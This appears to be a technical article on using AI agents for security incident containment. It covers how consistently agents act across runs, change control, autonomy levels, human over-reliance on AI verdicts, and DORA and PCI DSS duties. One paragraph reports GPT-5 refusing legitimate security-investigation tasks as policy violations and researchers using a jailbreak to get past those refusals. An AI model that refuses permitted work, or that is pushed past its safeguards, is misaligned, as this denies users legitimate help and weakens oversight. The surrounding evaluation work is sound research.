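Tool results change during an incident, and often they should. A threat intelligence service may list an address at noon that it had no record of at eleven, or the attacker may log out between two lookups. This affects playbooks too, but anyone can read a playbook to see how it will handle a changed result, while an agent has to be run to find out.

A fair test therefore has to make the tools return the same data each time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent queries real systems again, from a controlled replay against frozen data. If a live rerun gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the agent or the systems changed. A controlled replay needs a frozen copy of the environment, or at least saved answers and a rule for handling new queries, because the agent may ask something the second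 time that it didn't ask the first. The agent's memory must be frozen too, since an agent that remembers yesterday's incident starts today's with different input.

Model versions change less often but can alter many responses at once. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on 25 security investigations with 229 questions. Anthropic and Google each deprecated one of the tested models before the study appeared, so a SOC that had built on either model would have needed a replacement.

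Replacement models tend to perform better on average, but not on every task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fully solved eight investigations, compared with four for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the hardest memory analysis task, however, the newer model answered only 5 of 15 questions correctly, while the older one answered 8. This gap is from a single task and may be due to chance. A new model can also need different instructions. GPT-5 stopped some tasks with policy-violation errors, and the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions) to make it complete them. A SOC would do well to test a new model for such refusals before deploying it.

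### Agreement on decisions, tools and targets

Two runs of an agent on the same incident can agree in at least three ways. In decision agreement, both runs reach the same conclusion, such as "contain" or "dismiss". In sequence agreement, they call the same tools in the same order. In argument agreement, they also give those tools the same inputs, such as the same machine to isolate.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, defines scores for the last two. To compare the tool sequences of two runs, count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, and call that number d. Then

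sequence similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer list).

Responses A and B to the finance incident each have four actions and differ in three positions, so their similarity is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Argument consistency is the number of inputs that both runs share at a step, divided by the number of distinct inputs in either run at that step, averaged over the steps.

The three invented runs below show how these measures can give different results. Each call takes one input, FIN-22 is the finance workstation, and DC-01 is the domain controller.

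| Call | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List sessions | adm-07 | adm-07 | adm-07 |
| Isolate host | FIN-22 | FIN-22 | DC-01 |
| Disable account | adm-07 | adm-07 | adm-07 |
| Open ticket | "Suspicious connection" | "Possible intrusion" | "Suspicious connection" |

In all three runs, the decision is to contain the attack, and their sequence similarity is 1. Run 1 has an argument consistency of 0.75 with both run 2 and run 3, even though run 2 differs only in the wording of the ticket and run 3 prevents almost everyone in the organization from logging in.

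Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulated and always gave the same answer to the same request, so any variation came from the models. Average sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency was 0.69. About 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for clearer tasks.

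The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, a common default, so a SOC using a lower setting would probably see less variation. These models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind today's.

In the financial study, Khatchadourian of IBM used a stricter measure, the share of cases in which every run agreed. The records cover 2,957 runs on invented cases. In compliance triage, the agent investigates a suspicious transaction and chooses to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. In data operations, it investigates an error in a financial record and chooses to fix it, escalate it or quarantine the record. The table gives some of the results. Runs agree on "tool set" if they used the same tools, in any order and any number of times.

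| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same tool set | Same tool sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data operations | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In compliance triage, Sonnet repeated its decision in 41 of 50 cases but its tool sequence in only 22. The variation was fairly mild, because only the order of the tools or the number of calls changed. In data operations, Sonnet often used different tools. Given a record with a negative trade price, it ended with "quarantine" all three times but called the tool for escalating to a human only once. In a SOC, the same inconsistency could mean that the on-call engineer is woken for an incident on one run but not on another.

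An AI can call the same tools in the same order and still reach different decisions. GPT-OSS did this on three compliance cases, where its tool sequence was identical in every run.

Sonnet's figures would probably have been lower with eight runs, because more runs give an agent more chances to vary its answer. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs will in only 43%. The software also filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't read the model's answer. For data operations that default was "quarantine", so the logs don't show whether Sonnet chose it for the negative trade price. The logs also didn't reliably record the tool inputs, so the study can't measure argument agreement.

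Tests on security tasks are smaller but show similar results. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each investigation, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The scores were fairly stable, but the models didn't always use the same commands on similar questions, and a single wrong command could change the outcome. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three identical rounds of searching plugins for a known flaw. Gemini came close, but the paper compared some of the others to a coin flip.

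When Barbieri and colleagues reran their 200 test incidents, the share of plans that broke a rule stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%. That doesn't establish that each incident got the same plan every time, because an average over many incidents can hide differences in how each one was handled from run to run.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They score repeatability of outcomes separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that always fails scores 1, the maximum. The current leading models are newer than any in the study and may well be more reliable,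 but their accuracy alone can't show that.

### Why the target matters most in containment

Yagubyan found that runs with more similar tool sequences succeeded more often (90% of the time, against 61% for the less similar half), but that the consistency of tool arguments had no significant relationship with success. That makes sense for office work, where a search for "Alice" finds the same person as a search for "alice".

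The arguments in a containment action specify which machine goes offline, which account loses access, which range of addresses the firewall blocks, or how many hours the block lasts. Changing one character in a host name can turn a minor interruption into an outage, even when the decision and tool sequence stay the same. An organization that reports only that "the agent contained the threat in ten runs out of ten" omits the most important information, which is the arguments the agent used in each run.

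Differences in message wording also lower the score of 0.69, and a step counts as a complete mismatch if the runs called different tools, so the score does not mean that an agent picks the wrong machine 31% of the time. When an alert names the infected workstation, the agent only has to copy the name, which is probably much more repeatable than composing a search. The risk is greater when the agent has to work out the target, as when tracing a stolen account across several machines. None of these experiments had an agent isolate real or simulated hosts, so it is unknown how often the target changes between runs.

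A SOC could measure repeatability by counting differences only in the inputs that affect production systems, ignoring ticket text and search wording. It could also run the agent several times during an incident and act only if the agent selects the same target every time, though this would add some delay. If each run had an independent 1% chance of selecting the domain controller by mistake, the same mistake would occur in all three of three runs in one in a million incidents on average.

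However, such mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), points out that an agent may repeat a decision because it repeatedly overlooks the same fact. Agreement between runs therefore protects mainly against random errors.

### Fixing the order of the steps

Another approach lets the model work only inside a sequence that ordinary code controls. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested this on two invented tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying ten contract clauses. Each task had four stages in a fixed order, with one permitted tool per stage. Code checked the result of each stage and allowed a limited number of retries.

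Dhage then added a planning gate. Before using any tool, the model had to submit a plan listing each stage and its tool, and code rejected any plan that didn't match the fixed sequence. The table gives the share of 100 runs whose complete record was identical to the most common one.

| Task and model | No constraints | Fixed stages and tools | With planning gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
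| Contracts, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contracts, Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Fixing the stages and tools made repeatability significantly worse in two of the four cases. The tool sequences were already nearly identical without any constraints. Most of the differences between runs were in the wording of the model's plan, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. With the gate in place, the software recorded the approved stage and tool names instead of the model's own text. Much of the improvement therefore came from leaving the wording out of the comparison, and the agent's actions changed far less than the scores suggest.

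With the gate, Qwen finished 14% to 25% faster than with no constraints, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, probably because it had to resubmit more plans. The larger limitation for incident response is that the tasks had no branches and the model had no real choice of tools. A harness like this would make the response to the finance incident very repeatable, but it would miss what the playbook misses.

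*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares program control with model control more directly. Lwin and Kumar used three models to translate old business software into Python, keeping the prompts, tools and source programs the same. In one arrangement, code fixed the order of the steps and the retry rules, while in the other the model decided what to do next and when to stop.

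Accuracy was nearly equal under program control and model control. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the translated programs gave the right output on 96.6% of test inputs under program control and 96.4% under model control. Program control was also slightly better in its weakest runs, with a 5th-percentile accuracy of 95.9% against 95.6%. But model control more often produced a translation that passed every test (91.8% against 90.2%), and the other two models followed the same pattern. The clearest difference was that program control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens.

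This is decent evidence that when the steps are well known, letting a model choose them adds expense but little accuracy. It's weaker evidence for how a model would handle a novel attack. Every translation in the study had tests that showed whether it worked, and the program could be run again if it failed. A SOC has no such test for isolating a server and can't undo the outage that isolation causes.

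*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) claims complete consistency in incident response. The study compared sending a small model, TinyLlama, a single request with sending it three in a row, for diagnosis, repair steps and risks. In 116 trials of each arrangement, the three-request version scored 0.692 for decision quality every time. Drammeh concludes that this consistency makes such systems ready for production.

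The zero variance is in the score, so the actions themselves could still have differed between trials. The score gives 40% of its weight to whether an action is feasible, 30% to whether it contains specifics such as a version number, and 30% to how many words it shares with the known solution. All the trials concerned one faulty software update, not an attack, and the solution was to return the login service to version 2.3.0. By the published formula, "rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" scores 0.85, and so does "rollback auth-service to v2.2.0", which would install the wrong version. The score therefore doesn't detect this kind of argument error, which matters in containment.

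Drammeh's "agents" are also three prompts that ordinary code sends in a fixed order, so the design is a workflow. Drammeh ran the trials at a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed and didn't compare the recommended actions across trials.

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* uses "consistency" to mean how close together the planner's predicted recovery times are for different candidate actions. In one worked example, the candidates are isolating a database server, blocking an address and updating firewall rules, with predicted times of 10, 12 and 11. Their consistency score is about 0.55, compared with almost zero when the predictions are 5, 60 and 120. The score may be a useful sign of whether the model's output is reliable, but three quite different responses can count as consistent with one another.

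### Human analysts vary too

Defenders of agents can reply that people don't respond consistently either. Two analysts might well handle the finance incident differently, and one analyst might handle it differently at the end of a long night. *SoK* (2026), a review of the factors that influence incident response, describes standard procedures as a way to make every analyst respond similarly to a given incident. It also identifies a basic conflict between that aim and the analysts' creativity.

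The objection is plausible but hard to quantify. Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Play It by the Books?*, studied incident response playbooks and the factors that influence them. But published figures on how often analysts depart from a playbook, comparable to Sonnet's 82% and 44%, are hard to find. Collecting them would mean giving several analysts the same evidence and recording every lookup and action. Testing the same analyst twice is harder still, because people remember interesting cases.

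How much the objection matters depends on what the agent replaces. If analysts currently choose the containment steps by hand, the organization loses little repeatability by switching to an agent that varies about as much as they do. If a SOAR playbook currently determines the steps, the organization gives up repeatability it already has, and analysts' inconsistency is irrelevant because they weren't making the decision. Scale matters too, because an analyst applies an unusual idea to one incident at a time, while an agent with the right permissions could act on dozens of machines before anyone reads the first ticket.

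Agents are much easier to test than analysts. A SOC could freeze the evidence from 50 closed incidents, run its agent on each of them ten times overnight, and ask five analysts to work through the same set. It could then compare decisions, tool sequences and targets separately to see whether the agent varies more than its staff, and whether the differences are in ticket wording or in which machines go offline.

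## Change control when nobody approved the exact steps

A SOC can replay old incidents to see how often its agent picks the wrong machine, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent may isolate machines at all. In most large organizations, that decision falls under change control, the rules for reviewing, approving and recording changes to production systems. Isolating a server is such a change, even if it lasts only an hour.

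### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, divides changes into three types. For a normal change, such as moving a database to new hardware, an engineer writes a proposal, someone assesses the risk, and a manager or a board approves it before work starts. An emergency change can't wait for that process, usually because of an outage or an attack, so a smaller group approves it quickly and finishes the paperwork afterwards. A standard change is a low-risk, well-documented procedure, such as replacing a faulty laptop, that the organization approves once and staff can then repeat without asking again.

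Local policies supply the details. Tarleton State University's *CM-3*, for example, calls for a process that covers how staff classify and prioritize changes, deploy emergency changes, and authorize exceptions.

Introducing or editing a playbook is a normal change. A reviewer reads the branches, an engineer tests them, and a manager approves them. Each later run is a standard change because it follows the approved steps. The finance playbook could isolate fifty workstations in a year under one approval.

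Standard change approval suits an agent less well than a playbook. A change board could approve isolating a workstation or disabling an account as a standard change, since each action is equally well understood whether an agent or a playbook requests it. But approving each action separately is not the same as approving every combination of them. Isolating all of payroll on payday would be far more disruptive than isolating one payroll clerk's laptop. The board can check which actions a playbook combines and in what order, but an agent doesn't decide this until the incident, after the board has met.

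The organization could instead treat every agent action as an emergency change. A person would then have to approve each one, and the SOC would handle dozens of incidents a week under a procedure meant for exceptions.

### What the approver of an agent signs

The other option is a standing authorization, whose approver signs off on action types, targets, conditions, limits and an expiry date, but not on a sequence. An invented one for the finance department might look like this:

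| Term | What the approver signs |
|---|---|
| Action types | Isolate a host; end an account's sessions; disable an account |
| Targets | Employee workstations and ordinary accounts; a person must approve any action on a server or an administrator account |
| Conditions | The EDR software has raised an alert, and a threat intelligence service lists the outside address as an attacker's |
| Limits | Five workstations and two accounts per incident |
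| Expiry | After six months, or when the model changes |

The playbook's code isolates the finance workstation, FIN-22, and disables adm-07, the administrator account logged in there. The record shows the playbook's version, who approved it and which branch ran. The manager approved the step "disable the account logged in on the workstation", probably with ordinary employees in mind, but nobody approved disabling adm-07 specifically.

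Under the standing authorization, the agent may isolate FIN-22 at once because it is a workstation and the conditions hold. The agent also finds the open session on the domain controller and proposes response A, which would end all of the account's sessions and disable the account. Both steps affect an administrator account, so the agent must page the on-call engineer. If the engineer agrees within two minutes, containment is better than the playbook offered, and a named person has approved the risky part. If the engineer is asleep, the attacker keeps a working administrator account that the playbook would at least have disabled.

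This authorization therefore makes response A close to response B, and restricts the agent in exactly the kind of incident that playbooks handle badly. The board could also let the agent act on administrator accounts, and accept that it will sometimes lock out the person trying to fix the problem. The playbook's author faced the same choice, but could make it without noticing by writing "account" instead of "ordinary account".

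### What NIST SP 800-53 requires

SP 800-53 is a catalog of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. It applies to federal systems, and many other organizations adopt it by choice, though some of them must also follow binding rules such as DORA, the EU's law for the financial sector. Two of the catalog's controls, CM-3 (configuration change control) and IR-4 (incident handling), bear directly on response agents.

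Both texts are older than response agents. According to the web page for NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the minor release of August 27, 2025 didn't change CM-3 and updated only the references to related controls in IR-4. NIST is drafting versions of the catalog for AI agents. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a vendor's guide, dates the annotated outline for this work to January 2026.

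CM-3, which CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces, first requires the organization to determine which types of changes it will control. The organization must then review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it with security and privacy in mind, document the decision and keep records. An organization could therefore exclude the temporary isolation of a workstation from the process. It would be harder to exclude the agent itself, because NIST's discussion of the control includes operational procedures and configuration settings.

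CM-3 has additional requirements for higher-impact systems. For high-impact systems, CM-3(1) requires automated mechanisms that prohibit changes until the designated approvals arrive. A standing authorization satisfies this only if an assessor accepts approval of a class of changes as approval of each change within it. For moderate- and high-impact systems, CM-3(2) requires the organization to test and validate changes before finalizing them. A team can do that for a playbook and for an agent's isolation tool, but not for a combination of steps that the agent has yet to choose.

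IR-4 has the most awkward requirement for agents, which is that the rigor, intensity, scope and results of incident handling be "comparable and predictable across the organization". This wording is from the *Incident Response* page of FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for US government use. NIST added the requirement in Revision 5, according to Open Security Architecture, a site that tracks the catalog.

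The sentence doesn't mention steps, so two runs of the same agent would probably comply even if they queried different logs before disabling the same account. Responses A and B would be hard to defend because they leave the administrator account in opposite states.

The enhancements to IR-4 show how much automation NIST envisioned. IR-4(1) requires automated mechanisms to support incident handling, but the examples in myctrl.tools' *IR-4 (01) Incident Handling* are incident management systems and tools for collecting evidence. IR-4(2), which covers "dynamic reconfiguration", is closer to containment. According to myctrl.tools' *IR-4(2) Dynamic Reconfiguration*, this includes changing router rules and isolating parts of a system to stop an attack. The organization has to list the types of reconfiguration and the components they apply to, and set time frames. Those details make up most of a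 standing authorization, and the control doesn't mention a sequence of steps. IR-4(5), listed on FedRAMP's *Incident Response (IR)* page, provides for disabling a system automatically when certain security violations occur.

These controls don't forbid an agent from choosing the order of its steps. But they leave blanks for the organization to fill in beforehand, and it can't fill them by just giving the agent permission to "contain the threat."

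### Model, prompt and tool changes

A playbook changes when somebody edits it, and its history records the edit. An agent's behavior also depends on its model, standing instructions (the prompt), tool descriptions and software settings. Changing any of these can change the response to an incident, even if every playbook and permission stays the same.

Suppose the description of the isolation tool reads, "Cuts a host off from the network. Use only after confirming an attack." An engineer deletes the second sentence to make room for more tools. The description is part of the model's input for every decision, so the agent may start isolating hosts on weaker evidence. A change board would see only a small documentation edit.

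A flaw in ordinary software can also change who controls containment. Vectra AI describes one, published in August 2026 as CVE-2026-72665, that let people who could write and evaluate detection rules trigger response actions without the permission those actions normally need. The supplier has patched it. A SOC that reviewed only its playbooks would not have noticed that its rule writers could contain machines.

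Practitioners don't seem very worried about changes in the model. The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed engaged little with model drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. Over-reliance ranked above hallucination as a concern.

Versioning is the easier part of the remedy. A SOC can pin the exact model version, keep the prompt, tool descriptions and settings in one repository, and record the version of the whole bundle with every action. It can then tell which version isolated a particular server and go back to an earlier one, until the supplier retires the old model. The SOC can tell from a version number only that something changed, so it still has to find out what difference the change makes.

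Regression tests check a new version of the agent by running old cases through it and comparing the results. *SIR-Bench* (2026), which ran an investigation agent ten times on 794 test cases, indicates how small a change such tests can detect. On average, the agent recognized 97.1% of the real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms, and its scores typically varied by one to three percentage points between runs. A two-point drop on a single run could therefore easily be chance. With ten runs of each version, the uncertainty in the difference falls to between 0.4 and 1.3 points, so a real drop of three or four points would be noticeable.

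The average can hide differences between kinds of false alarm, though. The agent dismissed 82.7% of false alarms about misconfigured systems but only 61.0% of those about brute-force password guessing. A new version could improve on one kind and get worse on the other without changing the overall score. Vectra AI also points out that the 794 cases come from only 129 incident patterns, all in one type of cloud log.

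Rare accidents are even harder to catch. Ruling out a rate of one harmful response in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 error-free tests, far more than the 794 cases. A test that scores only verdicts would also miss a new version that reaches the right verdict but isolates the wrong machine.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Many organizations have no written authorization for their AI that they could review when the model changes. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Colleagues can also disagree about what their AI may do. In Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, part of a vendor survey, 18% of executives believed their AI had a high degree of autonomy, a larger share than in other roles.

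In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes recording such authorizations in a table, with one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row states how independently the AI may act, who answers for it, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, what would reopen the decision, and when the row expires.

Zeltser sorts actions into five classes (Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete), and each class in a row gets its own level:

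- L0, Manual: a person does all the work.
- L1, Advisory: the AI recommends, and a person acts.
- L2, Supervised: the AI acts after a person approves.
- L3, Conditional: the AI acts alone within set limits.
- L4, Independent: the AI acts alone, and a person audits it afterwards.

In a short version for the training organization SANS, Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority because L3 is the first level where nobody approves each action.

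The sample row for isolating machines starts at L2. An analyst approves each isolation, and an incident response lead approves isolating any server or any group of more than five workstations. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the accountable manager may raise the agent to L3, but only for high-confidence detections and at most five workstations per incident. Two false isolations in a quarter are grounds for returning it to L2. If the row expires before anyone renews it, every level above L2 drops to L2.

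An action is a Write if the AI can undo every change itself, in the same system and without a saved copy. Otherwise, it is a Delete. Isolating a machine is a Write because the AI can reconnect it. Killing a process is a Delete because nothing can restore what was in its memory.

Under this test, disabling adm-07 is a Write, because the agent can enable the account again. Ending its session on the domain controller is probably a Delete, because the agent can't restore the work that was open there. Suppose a SOC allows action on administrator accounts and sets Write at L3 and Delete at L2, which looks prudent. The agent would disable adm-07 immediately but wait for approval before ending the session, so the attacker would stay logged in to the domain controller, just as under the playbook. Zeltser lets a team set the same kind of Delete at different levels in different workflows, so the row's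 author could fix this, but only after noticing how the two actions depend on each other.

Text that attackers can influence creates a similar difficulty. When an agent reads untrusted content, such as incoming email, Zeltser recommends keeping high-impact actions at L2 or lower, or tightening their limits. Nearly all response agents read such content, because logs contain file names and commands that attackers chose. Applied strictly, the advice would require human approval for most containment, though it allows exceptions with tight limits, such as the five-workstation limit in the sample row.

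Zeltser also wants SOCs to reopen the decision after a significant model change, because the agent's record comes from the old model. This is sensible but may conflict with the quarter-long trial. A SOC that changes models every three months and restarts the trial each time would never reach L3. Replaying closed incidents with the new model could provide some of the missing evidence sooner.

The matrix is a management tool with invented sample values, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on incidents. Its classes are coarse, since isolating a laptop and isolating a domain controller both count as Writes. Most of the protection comes from the limits in each row and the software that enforces them. Zeltser advises giving the agent a separate identity for each workflow, with only the permissions in that workflow's row, and warns that few products can hold one class of action for approval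 while letting another run.

### The cost of waiting for approval

An action outside the authorization has to wait for a person to approve it. How much harm the delay causes depends on how fast that person answers and how fast the attacker moves.

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that, among 250 security leaders and practitioners surveyed, the median time before an analyst picked up an alert was 23 minutes and the average was 55. It also cites the security company CrowdStrike's figures for breakout time, which is how long a criminal intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. The average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. If an approval request waited as long as the median alert, the approver would have six minutes left to stop an average intruder.

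The real delay may well be shorter, because an agent can page the on-call engineer and attach the evidence it has collected. A SOC can also let the agent take a small, reversible step while it waits, as the finance authorization does in letting it isolate FIN-22 first. Neither measure would stop the 27-second attack if the step needed to stop it required approval.

The same survey produced the widely repeated figure that 57% of teams using AI have a person review every verdict. The research firm ViB conducted the survey. Kohgadai is director of product marketing at Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. Only 40% of the 250 respondents were running AI in their SOC, so the 57% represents about 57 of 100 respondents. Vectra AI repeats the figure, and in one table gives the sample as all 250.

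The figure also covers closing alerts, not containment. For containment, 44% of the AI users let the AI recommend actions that a person carries out, and 13% restrict it to reading and triage. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, and 13% extend that to medium-risk ones. No respondent allowed full autonomy. Approval by a person is therefore usual in this small sample, so it matters how well people do it.

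### How well people check an AI's decisions

According to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people who rely on automation sometimes follow bad advice (errors of commission) and sometimes overlook problems the system didn't flag (errors of omission). An engineer who approves isolating the wrong server makes an error of commission. One who accepts response B because the agent classified the commands on the domain controller as routine may be making an error of omission.

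*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomized trial at Microsoft in which 46% of analysts missed a malicious email that the AI had wrongly labeled safe, 2.7 times the 17% of analysts who missed it without the AI. This trial is probably the source of a claim in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, which says that analysts whom an AI had told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without it.

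Bono tested Microsoft's own product with 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each classified 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 did not. A third group got the emails in the AI's order of priority without knowing that an AI was involved. The AI had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono had to make up its mistakes, for instance by attaching the explanation for a harmless Microsoft 365 message to a malicious one that imitated Microsoft 365.

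Each queue contained one malicious email falsely labeled "safe", so the well-known ratio comes from about 26 missed emails in one group and 9 in the other. The difference is too large to be chance, but the exact ratio is uncertain, and it describes mistakes that were made to look plausible.

Trusting the AI also reduced false alarms. Analysts without it wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails, and analysts with it only 14%. Over 100 queues like these, the AI would prevent about 400 false alarms and cause 29 more missed attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack does. Bono concludes that people add little by rechecking emails the AI labels safe, and supports letting the product close them on its own. A SOC could conclude the opposite for administrator accounts, where one missed attack may do more harm than hundreds of false alarms, and look for a better way to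 check.

The paper also reports that analysts didn't simply accept the AI's "malicious" verdicts. When such a verdict was wrong, 54% of the analysts who saw it agreed, but 48% of the control group made the same mistake without seeing it. With groups of this size, though, a rough calculation gives a range from 13 points fewer mistakes to 25 points more among analysts who saw the verdict, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

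*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports similar evidence from a working SOC, where an AI companion drafted verdicts for analysts. Analysts disagreed with it outright on seven tickets, all of which the AI had drafted as "malicious" and the analysts closed as benign. Only one was a clear error by the AI. Five were disagreements about how much an address's clean reputation should count against a suspicious signature. The researchers take the error that an analyst caught as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. But no analyst changed a "benign" draft to "malicious", which is the direction in which Bono found the problem. This could mean either that the AI never wrongly drafted "benign" or that nobody caught it when it did.

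In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people working with a language model on phishing and intrusion detection accepted its suggestions more readily when it appeared confident, whether or not it was right. Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An approval screen for response B would therefore do better to show the commands from the domain controller than a confident paragraph about them.

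The same summary reports that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. At an approval gate, the engineer could review the evidence on adm-07 and decide whether to disable it before seeing the agent's proposal. This takes longer, so a SOC might reserve it for servers and administrator accounts. The SOC could also copy Bono's method by including a few deliberately wrong requests in its drills, with the actions disconnected, and counting how many its engineers approve.

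## What regulators and auditors require of automated response

An organization that changes its own rules for approving containment must still follow the law and the contracts that let it accept payment cards. These outside rules impose four separate duties: to record what happened, to approve changes, to test controls, and to keep a person in charge. Meeting one duty doesn't satisfy the others. For example, an engineer who can stop an agent at any moment is in charge of it, but may not have approved the actions it has already taken.

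None of the laws and standards discussed here requires an automated system to respond to the same incident with the same steps every time. Several do require an organization to decide in advance what kinds of action it will take, and it can show that it has done so more easily with a playbook than with an agent.

### Financial companies under DORA

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. Article 9 requires them to design their networks so that they can cut or divide connections instantly. Under the same article, their methods "may include" automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during an attack, so automation is optional. A second EU regulation, which sets technical standards under DORA, also requires measures to isolate devices and parts of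 the network temporarily where necessary. A bank could comply by having an engineer, a playbook or an AI agent carry out the isolation.

The stricter part of Article 9 requires a company to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to its information systems in a controlled way. Read literally, this includes cutting the finance workstation off from the network, and nobody can run a full test and approval process during an attack. The technical standards therefore let staff document, assess and approve emergency changes after making them. An agent at a bank could isolate a machine at two in the morning and have a manager approve it at nine, if the bank has adequate safeguards for such changes. NIST's control for high-impact systems is less flexible because it blocks changes until they are approved.

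This exception fits the agent's actions much better than it fits changes to the agent itself. A bank chooses when to install an agent, edit its prompt or replace its model, so it would struggle to call any of these an emergency. The ordinary process then applies, and staff have to document the purpose, scope and expected outcome of the change, prepare a way to reverse it, and work out how it affects existing security measures. DORA also requires a risk assessment for each major change to the processes that support business functions, and replacing a set of playbooks with an agent might well count as one. Staff can describe the expected outcome of a new playbook branch in one sentence, but for a new model they would need to give test results with error rates.

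The people who approve a change must also be independent of those who request and carry it out. If a SOC's agent requests an isolation and a second agent run by the same team approves it, a supervisor could reasonably object that no one independent approved the change. The regulation doesn't mention agents, so this is an inference, but it's a cautious one for a bank to work from.

DORA comes closest to requiring a playbook in its rules on response plans. Companies' plans must enable containment suited to each type of incident. Under the technical standards, a plan must set out the conditions that activate it, the actions to take, and the conditions for declaring success. A plan that said only that the agent will decide what to do would barely describe the actions. But the standards don't prescribe an order of steps, and they require alternatives when the main recovery measures aren't feasible.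 A standing authorization that lists action types, targets and conditions would supply much of what a plan needs, though the company would still have to define success.

Companies must test their response and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions. Most companies must include a cyberattack among the scenarios. One annual exercise can show that a playbook works as written, but an agent that handles the exercise well may respond differently to the next attack, so a bank can meet the testing requirement and still know little about how its agent behaves.

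After a major incident disrupts a company's core activities, DORA requires a review of whether staff followed the established procedures and whether the actions taken were effective. The two answers can differ, as in the finance incident, where the playbook ran exactly as written but left the attacker on the domain controller. Response A might have removed the attacker, but it would fail the first part of the review if the playbook was the bank's only written procedure.

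The identity rules also require every system that accesses a bank's information to have a unique identification, and users to be identifiable for their actions at all times. If an agent isolated a machine using an engineer's administrator account, the engineer would appear to have done it. The bank must also review access rights at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions, and avoid combinations of rights that someone could use to get around controls. An agent that can both edit detection rules and act on the resulting alerts could have such a combination.

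These articles give a company's management body final responsibility for technology risk and require detection systems to alert the staff in charge of response. They do not reserve containment decisions for people, and a bank can meet both requirements without having anyone approve each isolation in advance.

### Payment cards

Companies that store, process or transmit card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) under their contracts with banks and card companies. Version 4.0.1 is similar to DORA in most respects but more specific about logs and staffing.

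| Duty | DORA and its technical standards | PCI DSS 4.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Log access, changes, system operations and network traffic; the company sets the retention period | Log everything that people with administrative access do; keep logs for 12 months, the last three of them immediately available |
| Approve | Independent approval of changes; emergency changes may get it afterwards | Documented approval of production changes by authorized people |
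| Test | Test changes; test response plans yearly and after substantive changes to critical systems | Test that a change doesn't harm security; review and test the incident response plan yearly |
| Keep a person in charge | Management answers for technology risk; alerts go to response staff | Named staff available at all hours to respond to incidents |

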